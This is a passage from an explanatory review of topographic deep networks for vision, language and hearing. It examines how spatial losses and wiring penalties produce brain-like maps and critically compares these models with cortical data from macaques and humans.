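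This penalty alone produced only weak maps. Blauch and colleagues then added two constraints based on well-known facts about the cortex. A neuron usually either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all, and connections between areas come mainly from excitatory neurons. The main ITN therefore has an excitatory and an inhibitory unit at each position, and only excitatory units send signals to the next layer. To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers trained seven variants.

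| Only excitatory connections between layers | Separate excitatory and inhibitory units | Learned connections within layers | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | With or without | Weak |
| No | Yes | With or without | Somewhat stronger |
| Yes | No | With or without | Strong |
| Yes | Yes | With (main ITN) | Strong |

Excitatory connections between layers made the largest difference. For each variant, Blauch and colleagues chose the penalty strength that produced the strongest map, so a badly chosen penalty is unlikely to explain the weak maps.

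The sign of the weights affects whether short connections make neighbouring units respond alike. Suppose two neighbouring units both receive short connections from the same two inputs, which vary independently and by the same amount. With weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the summed inputs to the two units have a correlation of 0, even though the wires are as short as possible. With positive weights such as (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), the correlation is about 0.38, and no choice of positive weights can make it negative. Short excitatory connections thus make neighbours respond alike without any term in the loss that rewards similar responses.

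Something also has to stop all the units from becoming alike. The task helps, since identical units could not distinguish 300 categories. Layer normalization, which rescales the activity in a layer to a fixed average and spread, also makes the units compete, because some can be unusually active only if others are less so. Most variants without it were too unstable to train, and the rest had weaker maps. Blauch and colleagues compare the simplest successful variant to a self-organizing map, which also combines cooperation between neighbours with competition across the whole sheet.

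In the main ITN, clusters for faces, objects and scenes formed at matching positions in the three layers. They appeared in every training run, though not always in the same places. The excitatory and inhibitory units at each position had similar preferences, as neurons in a cortical column do, but they did not in a model without the wiring penalty. The similarity of two units' responses fell smoothly with the distance between them, even when the test images showed only objects. The map is therefore organized at a finer scale than the three domains, although training on three equally large domains may have helped make the division between them so clear.

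The clusters are specialized, but they are not separate modules. When the researchers switched off a fifth of the units in the last layer, centred on the peak of one cluster, recognition suffered most in that cluster's domain but also became significantly worse in the other two. Because a circular area could include units that belonged to other domains, they also tried removing the units most selective for a domain, wherever these were, and again all three domains suffered. Elsewhere in the layer, any group of about 100 neighbouring units carried enough information to distinguish faces from one another, and likewise objects and scenes.

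Raising the penalty strength tenfold cut the wiring loss by a factor of about 17 and had almost no effect on accuracy. Some of that reduction came from smaller weights. When Blauch and colleagues measured length alone for the strongest 1% of connections, it fell until the penalty strength reached about 0.1, then rose. The manuscript gives both 0.05 and 0.5 as the main model's penalty strength, so it is unclear whether the model is above or below that point. At equal penalty strength, the variants with clear clusters had the lowest wiring loss.

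### Does similarity stand in for short wiring?

The designs differ in what they smooth, when they fix the layout and how much of the convolutional network they keep.

| Design | What becomes smooth | When units get their positions | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organizing map on a finished network | Weights of the map's own units | Before fitting the map, on a fixed grid | Kept, unchanged |
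| TDANN | Responses | Before the main training, through swaps | Kept |
| All-TNN | Weights | Before training, on a fixed grid | No shared filters |
| TopoLoss | Weights | Before training, on a fixed grid | Kept, one position per filter |
| ITN | Nothing directly; long connections incur a penalty | Before training, on a fixed grid | Only below the mapped layers |
| Topographic autoencoder | Size of responses | Before training, on a fixed grid | Only below the mapped layer |
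| Local lateral connectivity | Responses, by averaging | Before training, on a fixed grid | Kept |

The All-TNN's loss and TopoLoss are both lowest when every unit has the same weights, and only the task prevents this. Identical weights do not minimise the TDANN's loss. Shrinking all the weights does not lower any of these three losses, but it does lower a wiring penalty and the squared difference between neighbours' weights, which Ranka and colleagues used.

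Vision models rarely penalize wiring length, largely because they are convolutional. A unit's connections to its neighbours would have different lengths at different places on the sheet, so a length penalty would favour different weights at each place, but a convolutional layer uses the same filter weights everywhere. Margalit and colleagues therefore smoothed responses within each layer and checked afterwards whether the wiring between layers had become shorter. Blauch and colleagues avoided the problem by putting their map above the convolutional layers.

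Lee and DiCarlo had already based their model on the assumption that placing similar neurons side by side saves wire. This assumption fits recordings from the visual cortex, where the correlation between neurons falls with distance. Blauch and colleagues object that this approach imposes a map from measured responses, when the aim is to explain the map by how neurons connect. The objection is strongest against the 2019 version, whose target came from macaque recordings. The later loss specifies only that similarity should fall with distance, not which features or categories should form clusters.

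The TDANN has no connections within a layer, so placing similar units side by side can only shorten the connections between layers. If an image activates a few compact clusters, a few bundles of fibres can reach all the active units, whereas scattered units would need many separate fibres. Margalit and colleagues found this kind of saving. They raise the possibility that developing brains, too, never control the length of these fibres directly and shorten them only by making neighbouring neurons respond similarly.

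The ITN tests the argument in the other direction, from short wires to similar neighbours. The link is weaker here, since the wiring penalty hardly produced a map without limits on the sign of connections. In *Growing Brains*, a penalty on length did gather units with the same function into compact groups, but Liu, Khona and colleagues defined function by how much a unit's activity varied in each task. That measure ignores sign, so two neighbours with exactly opposite responses would count as having the same function. The two results are compatible if short wiring brings together units that use the same inputs, while the signs of the connections determine whether those units also respond alike.

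## How well do the maps match those of the visual cortex?

A spatial loss rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, so a smooth map in the trained network is expected. Category patches can seem almost as predictable, because if some units prefer faces, the same loss will probably group them together. A critic could fairly object that clusters in such a model are poor evidence about the brain.

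However, the loss does not refer to faces, and a network that had learned nothing useful about them would have no face units to group together. The TDANN's loss compares units only within a limited neighbourhood, so it does not specify how many face patches the whole sheet should have. It also does not specify which patches should be close to each other, or how the network should behave when someone disturbs one.

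Models also differ in how much their designers built in. In 2019, Lee and DiCarlo trained ten networks and divided their sheets into squares 0.5 mm wide. The share of face-selective units fell with distance from the centre of a cluster, much as it does in one group of face patches in macaques. But Lee and DiCarlo had taken the target of their spatial loss from macaque recordings, so they came close to setting the width of the cluster in advance.

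Lee (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural network as a model of primate ventral visual stream*, tested properties that the spatial term does not specify. This version had two mapped layers, for the central and anterior parts of the macaque's inferotemporal cortex. Connected face clusters formed in both layers, and the network developed responses to faces that held across viewing angles. The clusters appeared after training on various fairly natural sets of images but not on highly unnatural ones, so the spatial term alone is not enough to produce them. Doshi and Konkle point out that this line of work looked only for faces, not for other categories or a division between animals and objects.

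### Orientation maps

Margalit and colleagues compared the TDANN's fourth convolutional layer with the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques, because sufficiently detailed maps of human V1 were not available. They showed the networks striped gratings and measured how sharply each unit preferred one tilt, how smoothly the preferred tilt changed across the sheet, and how many pinwheels the map contained. Ranges in the table cover several training runs.

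| | Sharply tuned units | Smoothness of tilt map | Pinwheel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 45% | 0.68 | about 3.1 |
| TDANN | 20–31% | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Same network, no spatial loss | 35–50% | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Untrained network, random positions | 1–3% | 0.03–0.04 | 0 |
| Self-organizing map of hand-picked features | 0% | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 |
| Self-organizing map of AlexNet's first layer | 0% | 0.81–0.86 | 0 |

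Comparison with the two self-organizing maps partly answers the charge of circularity. Both maps are smoother than macaque V1, but one has too many pinwheels and the other has none. A smooth map can consist of parallel bands without pinwheels, so smoothness does not determine the number of pinwheels. The TDANN comes closer to the macaque's number than either map, although it has roughly 30% fewer pinwheels than the macaque.

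The spatial loss made the network less like the brain on one measure, the share of sharply tuned units. Adding the loss reduced this share from about the macaque's level to well below it. Making neighbouring units respond alike apparently blurred some of the preferences that the map is supposed to display.

The TDANN's map is also coarser than the macaque's. Its preferred tilts repeat about every 3.5 mm, compared with 1 mm in the macaque. Margalit and colleagues counted pinwheels relative to this distance, so their pinwheel densities don't show the difference. Per square millimetre, the TDANN has only about one eighteenth as many pinwheels as the macaque. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to having built the sheet to human dimensions, and report that adding units can overcome it.

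Another concern is that the researchers used gratings both to sort the units before training and to test the finished map. No unit kept its preferred tilt, but the sorting may have placed units that share a filter next to each other, and such units prefer the same tilt however training changes the filter. This could explain why the network without a spatial loss scored 0.28 to 0.39 for smoothness instead of nearly zero. If that network used the same sorted positions, as seems likely, the spatial loss produced the rest of the TDANN's smoothness during training.

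The TDANN's map of preferred stripe width was about as smooth as the macaque's, with smoothness scores of 0.38 to 0.54 compared with 0.53. The paper gives the same figures for colour preference, so one of the two sets may have been copied by mistake.

### Patches for faces, bodies and places

For higher visual cortex, Margalit and colleagues compared the TDANN's ninth convolutional layer with fMRI recordings from the ventral temporal cortex of eight people. The people and the networks were shown the same 1,440 greyscale pictures of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. The study defined a patch as a connected area of strongly selective units covering at least 100 square millimetres.

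Neither the number of patches nor their average area differed significantly between the TDANN and the human brains. With so few brains and networks, that alone would be weak evidence of a match, but two other models did differ significantly from the brains on the same tests. The Interactive Topographic Network, whose map comes from a wiring penalty, had more than twice as many patches as the human cortex. Its selectivity maps were about as smooth as the human ones, so this is another case in which maps of similar smoothness had different patches. A self-organizing map of AlexNet's last layer had about as many patches as the human cortex, but they were too large.

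Some of the TDANN's patches were in the wrong places. Margalit and colleagues scored how much units for two categories occupied the same areas, from 0 (complete separation) through 0.5 (no relationship) to 1. For faces and bodies, the TDANN scored 0.63 to 0.71 and people scored 0.66 to 0.72. For faces and places, the TDANN scored only 0.14 to 0.26, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 in people, so it separated them too strongly. It also had patches for objects, which the human region lacks. Its face patches lay on either side of a large central place patch, whereas in people face patches lie nearer the side of the head than place patches do.

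Some of the agreement comes from choices informed by brain data. Margalit and colleagues chose the strength of the spatial loss (α) by comparing the resulting maps with those of brains, and they adjusted the patch-detection settings for each kind of model. They also used anatomy to set the sizes of the sheets and of the neighbourhoods within which the loss compares units. These sizes probably affect how large a patch can grow.

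Still, a single α had to fit several measures across two brain areas. Pinwheel density, patches and the smoothness of the category maps were closest to those in the brain at an α of 0.25. Tilt maps had the most realistic smoothness at 0.1, while the share of sharply tuned units was best when α was low. The maps deteriorated at high values of α. The best values fall in a fairly narrow range for so many measures, though some of them, such as smoothness and the presence of patches, are bound to change together.

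The best evidence against circularity comes from networks trained differently but with the same spatial loss. With α still at 0.25, networks trained to classify labelled photographs formed no category patches in the ninth layer, whereas self-supervised networks formed an average of 1.2. The smoothness of the face maps was 0.09 in the classification-trained networks and 0.44 in the self-supervised ones. Networks trained on noise or simple artificial patterns developed maps like those of V1 but not the later patches. A term that rewards similarity between neighbouring units is therefore not enough by itself to produce category patches.

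Margalit and colleagues conclude that self-supervised learning is critical for brain-like maps, but this comparison is not enough to show that. The same α does not have the same effect in both cases, because the two task losses differ in size and in how strongly they affect the weights. Networks trained on labels might need a larger α. Lee and DiCarlo's networks and the All-TNN all learned from labels and formed face clusters.

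The researchers also asked whether the spatial loss makes the network's responses more like the brain's, regardless of where the units are positioned. They measured how similar the patterns of selectivity were for each pair of categories, then compared these similarities between networks and brains using a rank correlation. The TDANN's correlation with human brains was 0.69 to 0.73, close to the 0.72 to 0.75 between different people's brains. But the network without a spatial loss reached 0.65 to 0.68, so most of this agreement came from the task.

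The spatial loss made no difference to how well weighted sums of many units predicted recorded brain responses. It improved the match only in a stricter test, which paired each small volume of scanned brain tissue with a single unit, and the match was best at an α of 0.25. A weighted sum can reconstruct a response that no individual unit has, so the stricter test better shows how single units respond.

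Spatial training also reduced the variety of response patterns. Margalit and colleagues measured this as effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the responses along the i-th principal component. Four components with equal variance give a value of 4. If one component has 70% of the variance and three others have 10% each, the value is about 1.9.

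Human ventral temporal cortex had a value of 16.7. The spatial loss lowered the self-supervised network's value from 27.8 to 13.2 and the category-trained network's from 76.8 to 42.7. Some decrease is almost inevitable when neighbouring units have to respond alike, but its size is less predictable. The TDANN ended up slightly below the human value, though nearer to it than its non-spatial counterpart.

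### Do smoother maps need shorter wires?

To test whether the TDANN's maps would reduce wiring in a brain, Margalit and colleagues calculated the length of fibre needed to connect the active parts of successive layers. For each photograph, they took the most active units in two neighbouring layers (the top 1% in the later layers). They added virtual fibres until the active units in the first layer were, on average, within 10 mm of the start of a fibre. A clustering algorithm placed the other ends among the active units of the second layer, and another algorithm paired starts with ends to keep the total length short.

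Total fibre length fell as α rose. It was also lower in the TDANN than in the category-trained version or one with the older spatial loss. Classification accuracy fell as the fibres became shorter, so Margalit and colleagues think low to intermediate values of α best balance accuracy against fibre length. The maps were also most like those of the brain at these values.

This calculation doesn't use the network's weights. The virtual fibres join places that are active at the same time, whether or not the model has strong connections between them. The result also depends heavily on the number of fibres. The calculation lays the two sheets side by side, and the later sheets are 70 mm wide, so a typical fibre is about that long whatever the map looks like.

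A loss that clusters units with similar responses reduces the number of fibres needed to reach them, so it should shorten the total fibre length almost by construction. The result supports the idea that a smooth map could reduce wiring in a brain that bundles its fibres this way, but it is not evidence that the TDANN's own strong connections are short. A more direct check would place one sheet on top of the other, as Blauch and colleagues did, and add up strength times length over the actual connections.

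### Does a face region require a face module?

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about why the brain has regions for faces and places. Some think these are separate modules with specialized machinery, perhaps innate. Others think the brain has one general system for telling things apart, and faces happen to occupy one part of its map.

Doshi and Konkle explored the second view by fitting a self-organizing map of 20 by 20 units to all 4,096 features of AlexNet's penultimate layer. AlexNet had no special branch for faces, and the map's learning rule was the same for every image.

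Units on one side of the finished map responded more to animals, and units on the opposite side responded more to inanimate objects. Along the perpendicular axis, the preferred stimuli changed from things that are small in the real world to things that are big. A cluster of face-selective units lay mostly in the animal zone and a cluster of scene-selective units mostly in the inanimate zone, as in the human brain. In one set of 240 pictures, the most face-selective unit responded more strongly to each of the 30 faces than to any other picture.

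The same procedure produced no large-scale division between animals and objects when Doshi and Konkle applied it to an untrained AlexNet or directly to pixels. Smoothly mapping arbitrary features is therefore not enough to produce this division, and the network has to learn suitable features first.

These features need not represent anything as abstract as "animal". Doshi and Konkle also used pictures too distorted for people to recognize, which kept some of the original texture and coarse shape. The map of animal and object preferences hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the maps for distorted and intact pictures. For big and small things, the correlation was 0.85.

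A face region can thus form without a mechanism specific to faces. This weakens the argument that selective regions must be innate modules, but it does not show how the brain acquires them. Doshi and Konkle mention evidence for innateness, including activity in the corresponding regions of people blind from birth, which visual experience cannot explain.

The map also differed from the human brain in having no separate region for bodies, because body and face preferences occurred in the same units. It had a cluster for cars, which the human brain lacks. Big and small animals activated different parts of the map, whereas in people they activate broadly the same zone. This last difference was already present in AlexNet's features, so arranging them better would not remove it. Training AlexNet on a different image collection made the layout of size and animals slightly more human-like, but still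 produced no body region.

Margalit and colleagues' version of Doshi and Konkle's map matched human brains poorly, scoring only 0.31 to 0.35 on the comparison of category patterns. However, they first reduced AlexNet's responses to four numbers and acknowledge that their version was not an exact replication, so the low score is weak evidence against the original map.

### A pattern in monkeys that the models lack

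Looking only for known categories can miss other kinds of organization. Yao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, passed 200,000 photographs through AlexNet and reduced its responses to 25 independent dimensions. For each dimension, they selected 50 photographs from either extreme and showed them to three macaques and four people during fMRI. They used the scans to measure the preference of every 2 mm square of the temporal lobe along each dimension.

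In the monkeys, the preferences changed gradually across the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. Along the groove, they alternated in narrower stripes, some of which responded most strongly to animals. Yao and colleagues used the map to predict that the gaps between these stripes, which had no known function, would respond to objects with fine textures. Further scans and recordings from single neurons confirmed this.

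They then trained 63 topographic networks, one for each combination of three architectures, seven rules for how similarity should change with distance, and three random starts. The networks' sheets had the same outline as the monkey's map, in case the shape of the cortex was responsible for the pattern. Neighbouring units became similar as the rules required, and face patches appeared.

The networks did not match the monkeys' pair of perpendicular gradients. Yao and colleagues calculated three indices that are high when such a pair is present, and all three monkeys scored higher on them than every network whose map varied on a comparable scale. A network can therefore match the cortex on face patches without matching its overall layout.

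As a control, the researchers rearranged a monkey's own preferences until similarity changed with distance according to one of their smoothness rules. The rearranged maps also lacked the perpendicular gradients. Placing similar preferences near each other is therefore not enough to produce the monkey's layout, even when the preferences are the monkey's own. It is not yet known what does produce it. The networks had positions only in one or two late layers, so a model with a map in every layer might do better.

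On the same indices, human maps were largely indistinguishable from those of the networks. This is a modest success for the models, because the human maps showed no clear evidence of perpendicular gradients, and a model could match them by lacking such gradients too. Yao and colleagues speculate that the need to recognize tools, letters and other artificial things distorted an older, more regular layout during human evolution. Whatever its cause, the difference between the species matters for judging the TDANN, because the TDANN's patches matched those of human brains, which may have been the easier test.

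### Recognizing objects in different places

Lu and colleagues trained All-TNNs, which have separate weights for each part of the image, on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They trained five networks at each of three strengths of the smoothness loss. The first layer developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and the last layer developed clusters for faces, places and tools. Without the smoothness loss, neighbouring units had unrelated preferences, so local connections and natural photographs were not enough to produce a map.

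In the trained networks, units near the centre of a layer detected many different features, while those towards the edge were more uniform. The loss did not dictate this pattern, and the design favours no location. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training photographs down and to the right by a fifth of their width, the varied region moved the same way. Its position evidently depends on where the photographs hold the most useful information.

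To test how much the varied areas mattered, Lu and colleagues switched off a quarter of the units. With α at 10, accuracy fell from 0.36 to 0.10 when these units came from varied areas, but only to 0.29 when they came from uniform ones. The researchers liken this to the way V1 devotes more neurons to the centre of gaze than to the periphery. The likeness is loose, because an All-TNN has the same number of units for every part of the image before any are switched off.

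Matching human behaviour is a harder test, because the training loss doesn't include human errors. Thirty people saw cut-out objects of 16 kinds. Each object appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing. For each kind of object, this gave a map of how accurately people recognized it at each position. Lu and colleagues then made equivalent maps for the networks.

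In the table, "overall match" is the average correlation between human and network accuracy maps. "Object-specific match" measures whether kinds of object with similar accuracy maps in people also have similar maps in the network. If accuracy is higher at the centre of the screen for all kinds of object, this can raise the overall match but not the object-specific match.

| Network | Overall match | Object-specific match |
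|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Separate weights, no smoothness loss | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| All-TNN, α = 10, self-supervised | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| TDANN, trained on labels | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| TDANN, self-supervised | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Highest score the human data allow | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Giving each location its own weights, without any smoothness loss, produced much of the improvement in the overall match. Adding the loss raised that match by up to 0.10 more. The loss had a larger effect on the object-specific match, which was more than twice as high in the All-TNN with an α of 10 as in the network without the loss. Lu and colleagues describe the All-TNN's object-specific score as more than nine times that of the convolutional network, but the convolutional score is close to zero, and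 even the best All-TNN is far below the limit set by the human data.

The self-supervised All-TNNs developed largely the same maps as the ones trained on labels, but had no object-specific match. A brain-like map is therefore not enough to produce human-like errors. The match may be missing because self-supervised training crops the photographs heavily, which disrupts the link between objects and their usual positions. The TDANNs' low scores are harder to interpret because these networks differ in architecture and training photographs as well as in sharing filters across the image, and Lu and colleagues call the comparison limited.

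Results in an earlier version of the work, by Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), suggest a simpler explanation for the match. People recognized objects better in the places where those objects usually appear in photographs. The correlation between accuracy and frequency was 0.56 for people, 0.45 for All-TNNs and 0.23 for convolutional networks. People and All-TNNs may therefore make similar errors partly because both have learned where objects tend to appear, which does not require neighbouring units to be similar.

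That version also included an analysis meant to link behaviour to the map itself. All-TNNs were more accurate at positions where an object produced the pattern of activity that objects of its kind usually produce in the last layer. But the network computes its answer from that layer, so a typical pattern should improve accuracy whether or not the units form a map. The analysis left out the relevant comparison, which was with the networks without a smoothness loss.

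### Predicting what stimulation does

Electrical stimulation or an injected drug affects all the neurons around one spot. A model can predict the effects only if its units have positions in space, so these experiments test the layout more directly than recordings do.

Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*, simulated three methods used in monkeys: electrical stimulation, suppression with light and suppression with the drug muscimol. They set the strength and spread of each simulated effect from recordings of neurons, without fitting anything to the animals' behaviour. They then tested whether a TDANN trained on labels reproduced the main findings of four published studies, such as changes in how monkeys judged faces.

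The TDANN reproduced all five of the effects tested, while a network with randomly placed units reproduced one. This shows that the layout matters, but the random network is a weak comparison. If units for faces are scattered at random, a local disturbance affects a mixture of units wherever it is applied, so it should rarely have a specific effect on faces. Almost any model with a face cluster might therefore do better. The tests also required a model to match only the qualitative pattern of the effects, not their size.

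In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) made predictions before running the experiment. They matched each electrode grid in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques to a position on a TDANN's sheet. For each electrode, they generated a series of seven images that changed gradually along the feature that site was tuned to. A monkey saw one image and chose which end of the series the image resembled more. The researchers stimulated the cortex on a random half of the trials, and they used the model to select the combinations of electrode and images that were predicted to shift the choices most.

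The first experiment compared predicted and observed shifts in the monkeys' choices across electrodes. The correlations were 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation. The confidence intervals were wide, from 0.20 to 0.89 in the first monkey. The average observed shift did not differ significantly from zero.

In the second experiment, which tested nine sites in one monkey, stimulation did shift choices significantly in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the size of the shift no longer followed the model's predictions. Mehrer and colleagues attribute this to declining electrode signal quality, which also prevented them from repeating the experiment in the other monkey. They have since removed the implants. No single experiment therefore showed both that stimulation had an effect and that the model could predict where the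 effect would be large.

They also simulated stimulation of face-selective sites in the model and translated the resulting activity into pictures. In some cases a second face appeared, or an existing face grew larger. When surgeons stimulated one patient's face-selective cortex, the patient reported seeing faces on top of other objects. The resemblance is striking, but it rests on selected examples, and the model provides no report of an experience to compare with the patient's.

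It is unknown how much the topography contributed to the monkey results. The image series came from the monkeys' own recordings, so some of the information about each site's tuning did not depend on the model's map. In the first monkey, an ordinary network without a spatial loss predicted the recorded responses about as well as the TDANN. Mehrer and colleagues did not test randomly chosen sites and images, and they leave the relevance of topography itself to future experiments.

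## Do the same methods work for language, sound and several senses at once?

If similar neurons sit together because this saves wiring, they should do so outside the visual cortex too, and a spatial loss should produce recognizable maps in networks trained on words or sounds. Most of these networks are transformers, so modellers first have to decide which of a transformer's units to place on the sheet.

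### What goes on the sheet

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of several hundred numbers. An attention layer computes three more lists for each token, called the query, key and value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. The higher the score, the more of the second token's value the first token receives. A feedforward layer then processes each token separately.

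The same units process every token, so no part of a sheet of these units is reserved for the first or last word of a sentence. The sheet of a convolutional TopoNet likewise has no retinotopy.

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, put the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention on square grids and changed the attention layer in two ways:

attention = softmax(Q M Kᵀ / √d) V W_local

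Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each one, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. M is a fixed table of ones and zeros that sums the queries in a small area around each key unit, which is called spatial querying. W_local connects each output unit only to nearby value units, which is called spatial reweighting. Only the connections between units on the grid are local, so a word can still draw on any other word.

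Suppose a query is (2, 1, 0) and a key is (1, 0, 3). The ordinary score is 2. If M adds the first two query numbers for the first key unit, the last two for the second, and the first and last for the third, the query becomes (3, 1, 2) and the score becomes 9. On a large grid, neighbouring key units have pools of query units that mostly overlap, so training tends to change those key units in similar ways. Larger pools lowered accuracy because summing discards detail.

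Spatial reweighting gave clear maps only when the local connections started out large and positive. The Interactive Topographic Network also needed excitatory connections between its layers. Locality alone therefore seems to have only a weak effect in language models too.

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) left attention unchanged and added a spatial loss like the TDANN's. The network has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer, and each layer's 784 outputs sit on a 28 by 28 sheet. Every layer has its own random layout because a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, and when all layers shared a layout, the network lowered its loss by repeating one pattern from layer to layer.

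In the language versions of TopoNets, Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to the first set of weights in each feedforward layer. They did so because earlier work suggested that those weights store what the model has learned about the world, whereas attention patterns change with every sentence.

### Clusters for verbs, nouns and living things

Binhuraib and colleagues trained a 16-layer Topoformer to fill in missing words, then tested it with eight sets of 76 sentences. Units in the last layer formed clear regions that preferred sentences about living or non-living things, concrete or abstract ones, and visual or motor ones. Preferences were much weaker when paired sentences differed in a single word, as in tests of grammar. The regions look more distinct on the maps than they are, because the maps show small deviations from an average activity that was nearly the same for living and non-living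 things.

The researchers compared this network with fMRI recordings of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They used 80% of the sentences to find pairs of patterns, one in the brain and one in the network, that rose and fell together, then tested the pairs on the rest. The first two pairs generally stayed correlated. An ordinary transformer could also be aligned with the brain, so the result supports the map only as a way to display what the network and the brain have in common.

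Rathi and colleagues tested whether units that prefer verbs and units that prefer nouns form clusters, as they do in fMRI recordings. They measured clustering with Moran's I:

I = (N / P) × Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the preference of unit i for verbs over nouns, x̄ is the average preference and N is the number of units. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and P is the sum of all the weights. A row of six units with preferences (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) has an I of 0.6, and the alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) has an I of −1. Random arrangements have an I of about 0.

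An fMRI measurement averages over many neurons, so the researchers also blurred the networks' activity before computing the preferences.

| | Moran's I | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same network, no spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Human left hemisphere (22 people) | 0.96 | – |

Blurring alone raised Moran's I to 0.60 in the network without a spatial loss, so much of TopoLM's 0.81 comes from the blur. The Topoformer scored even higher, although only about 11% of its units had a significant preference for either verbs or nouns. Moran's I measures how smooth a map is, and a map of negligible preferences can be smooth. Rathi and colleagues therefore conclude that TopoLM, but not the Topoformer, resembles the brain here. They caution that the Topoformer is not a proper control, since it was trained on much less text and works differently.

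Concreteness is a better test, because smoothness alone does not predict the result. An earlier fMRI study found regions that distinguished concrete verbs such as "knit" from concrete nouns such as "rice", but none that distinguished abstract verbs from abstract nouns. In TopoLM, Moran's I was 0.80 for the concrete words and 0.23 for the abstract ones. The network without a spatial loss scored 0.11 and 0.12, but its units are in random order, so it would score low even if they distinguished the words strongly. Counting the selective units in that network would show whether TopoLM's difference between concrete and abstract words comes from language training or from the spatial loss.

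TopoLM also developed clusters that responded more to sentences than to strings of invented words. Most of these clusters responded similarly to one another on other kinds of text, as human language areas do, partly because the researchers chose only clusters that passed the same test. Unlike the brain, TopoLM did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and neither did the network without a spatial loss.

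On BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, TopoLM scored 71% and its non-spatial counterpart 76%. TopoLM scored slightly higher on GLUE, a set of language tasks (0.68 against 0.65), and slightly lower on predicting brain recordings (0.78 against 0.80). The Topoformer scored 75.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary network with the same kind of attention. Deb and colleagues trained two GPT-style models, GPT-Neo and NanoGPT, with about 125 million weights each. On BLiMP, GPT-Neo did about as well with TopoLoss as without it, and NanoGPT with TopoLoss came close to its score without it.

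### What should a map of language look like?

Researchers can check a model of the primary visual cortex against the brain's orientation map, for instance by counting pinwheels. Text has no obvious counterpart to the orientation of an edge, because words are arbitrary symbols that don't vary along a physical scale. In language models, researchers can mostly look only for clusters of units that respond to particular categories, which are easier to reproduce than a map with a known geometry.

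The brain's layout for language is also less certain. *End-to-End Topographic Auditory Models Replicate Signatures of Human Auditory Cortex* (Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues, 2025) notes that the overall topography of the core language regions is debated, so it is unclear whether topographic language models are more biologically realistic than ordinary ones. If the language areas do respond similarly, there may be little large-scale structure for a model to match.

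One property that does vary continuously is a neuron's time window, meaning how far back in a text its response still depends on the words. Recordings suggest that neurons with similar windows cluster together. Deb and colleagues estimated the window of each unit in their language models by swapping words and measuring how the effect on the unit faded with distance. They report that the models reproduce this feature of the language cortex.

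### Maps of sound

Hearing is a fairer test than language because neurons in the early auditory cortex form a tonotopic map, arranged by sound frequency. Al-Tahan and colleagues applied TopoLoss to a ResNet-50 and a transformer that take in sound as an image of frequency over time. The networks, called TopoAudio, learned to recognize 793 words, 432 speakers and background noises.

To measure accuracy, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output. TopoAudio was about as accurate as the ordinary networks at classifying 50 kinds of environmental sound, 11 families of musical instrument and 35 spoken commands, whatever the strength of the loss. It also predicted fMRI responses in the auditory cortex equally well, with almost identical results in every layer of the ResNet.

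The ordinary networks had no visible map. TopoAudio had smooth maps of preferred frequency and of how fast a sound's loudness fluctuates, as well as patches for speech and music. In the ResNet, the frequency map appeared in early layers and the patches in a later one, much as in the brain. For the transformer, the researchers show both in the same layer, which gives no evidence of that progression. They judged the maps by eye, and caution that neuroscientists do not yet have a good description of how the auditory cortex is organized.

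To compare the networks with the brain numerically, they reduced the responses of each to six components and looked for components that responded mainly to music or speech. The music component had a median correlation with the brain's of 0.915 across the TopoAudio networks, against 0.84 for the ordinary ResNet. For speech, the figures were 0.56 and 0.30. This is evidence that the loss changed what the units respond to, but the comparison ignores where the units are, so it doesn't test the map.

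### Vision, sound and language on one sheet

TopoLM and TopoAudio have a separate sheet for each layer, while the cortex is continuous. In June 2026, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* introduced Topo-Omni, which puts all its layers on one sheet. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model with 32 layers for vision, 32 for sound and 36 for language and reasoning. They laid the vision and sound layers side by side, with the language layers above them. The spatial loss uses neighbourhoods that can cross the borders between layers and between senses.

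After each layer, a trainable weight matrix, W, converts the layer's activations into activity on the sheet, and its inverse converts that activity back before the next layer. For example, if W computed the sum and difference of two activations, 3 and 1 would become 4 and 2 on the sheet, and the inverse would recover the original values. At the start of training, W leaves the activations almost unchanged.

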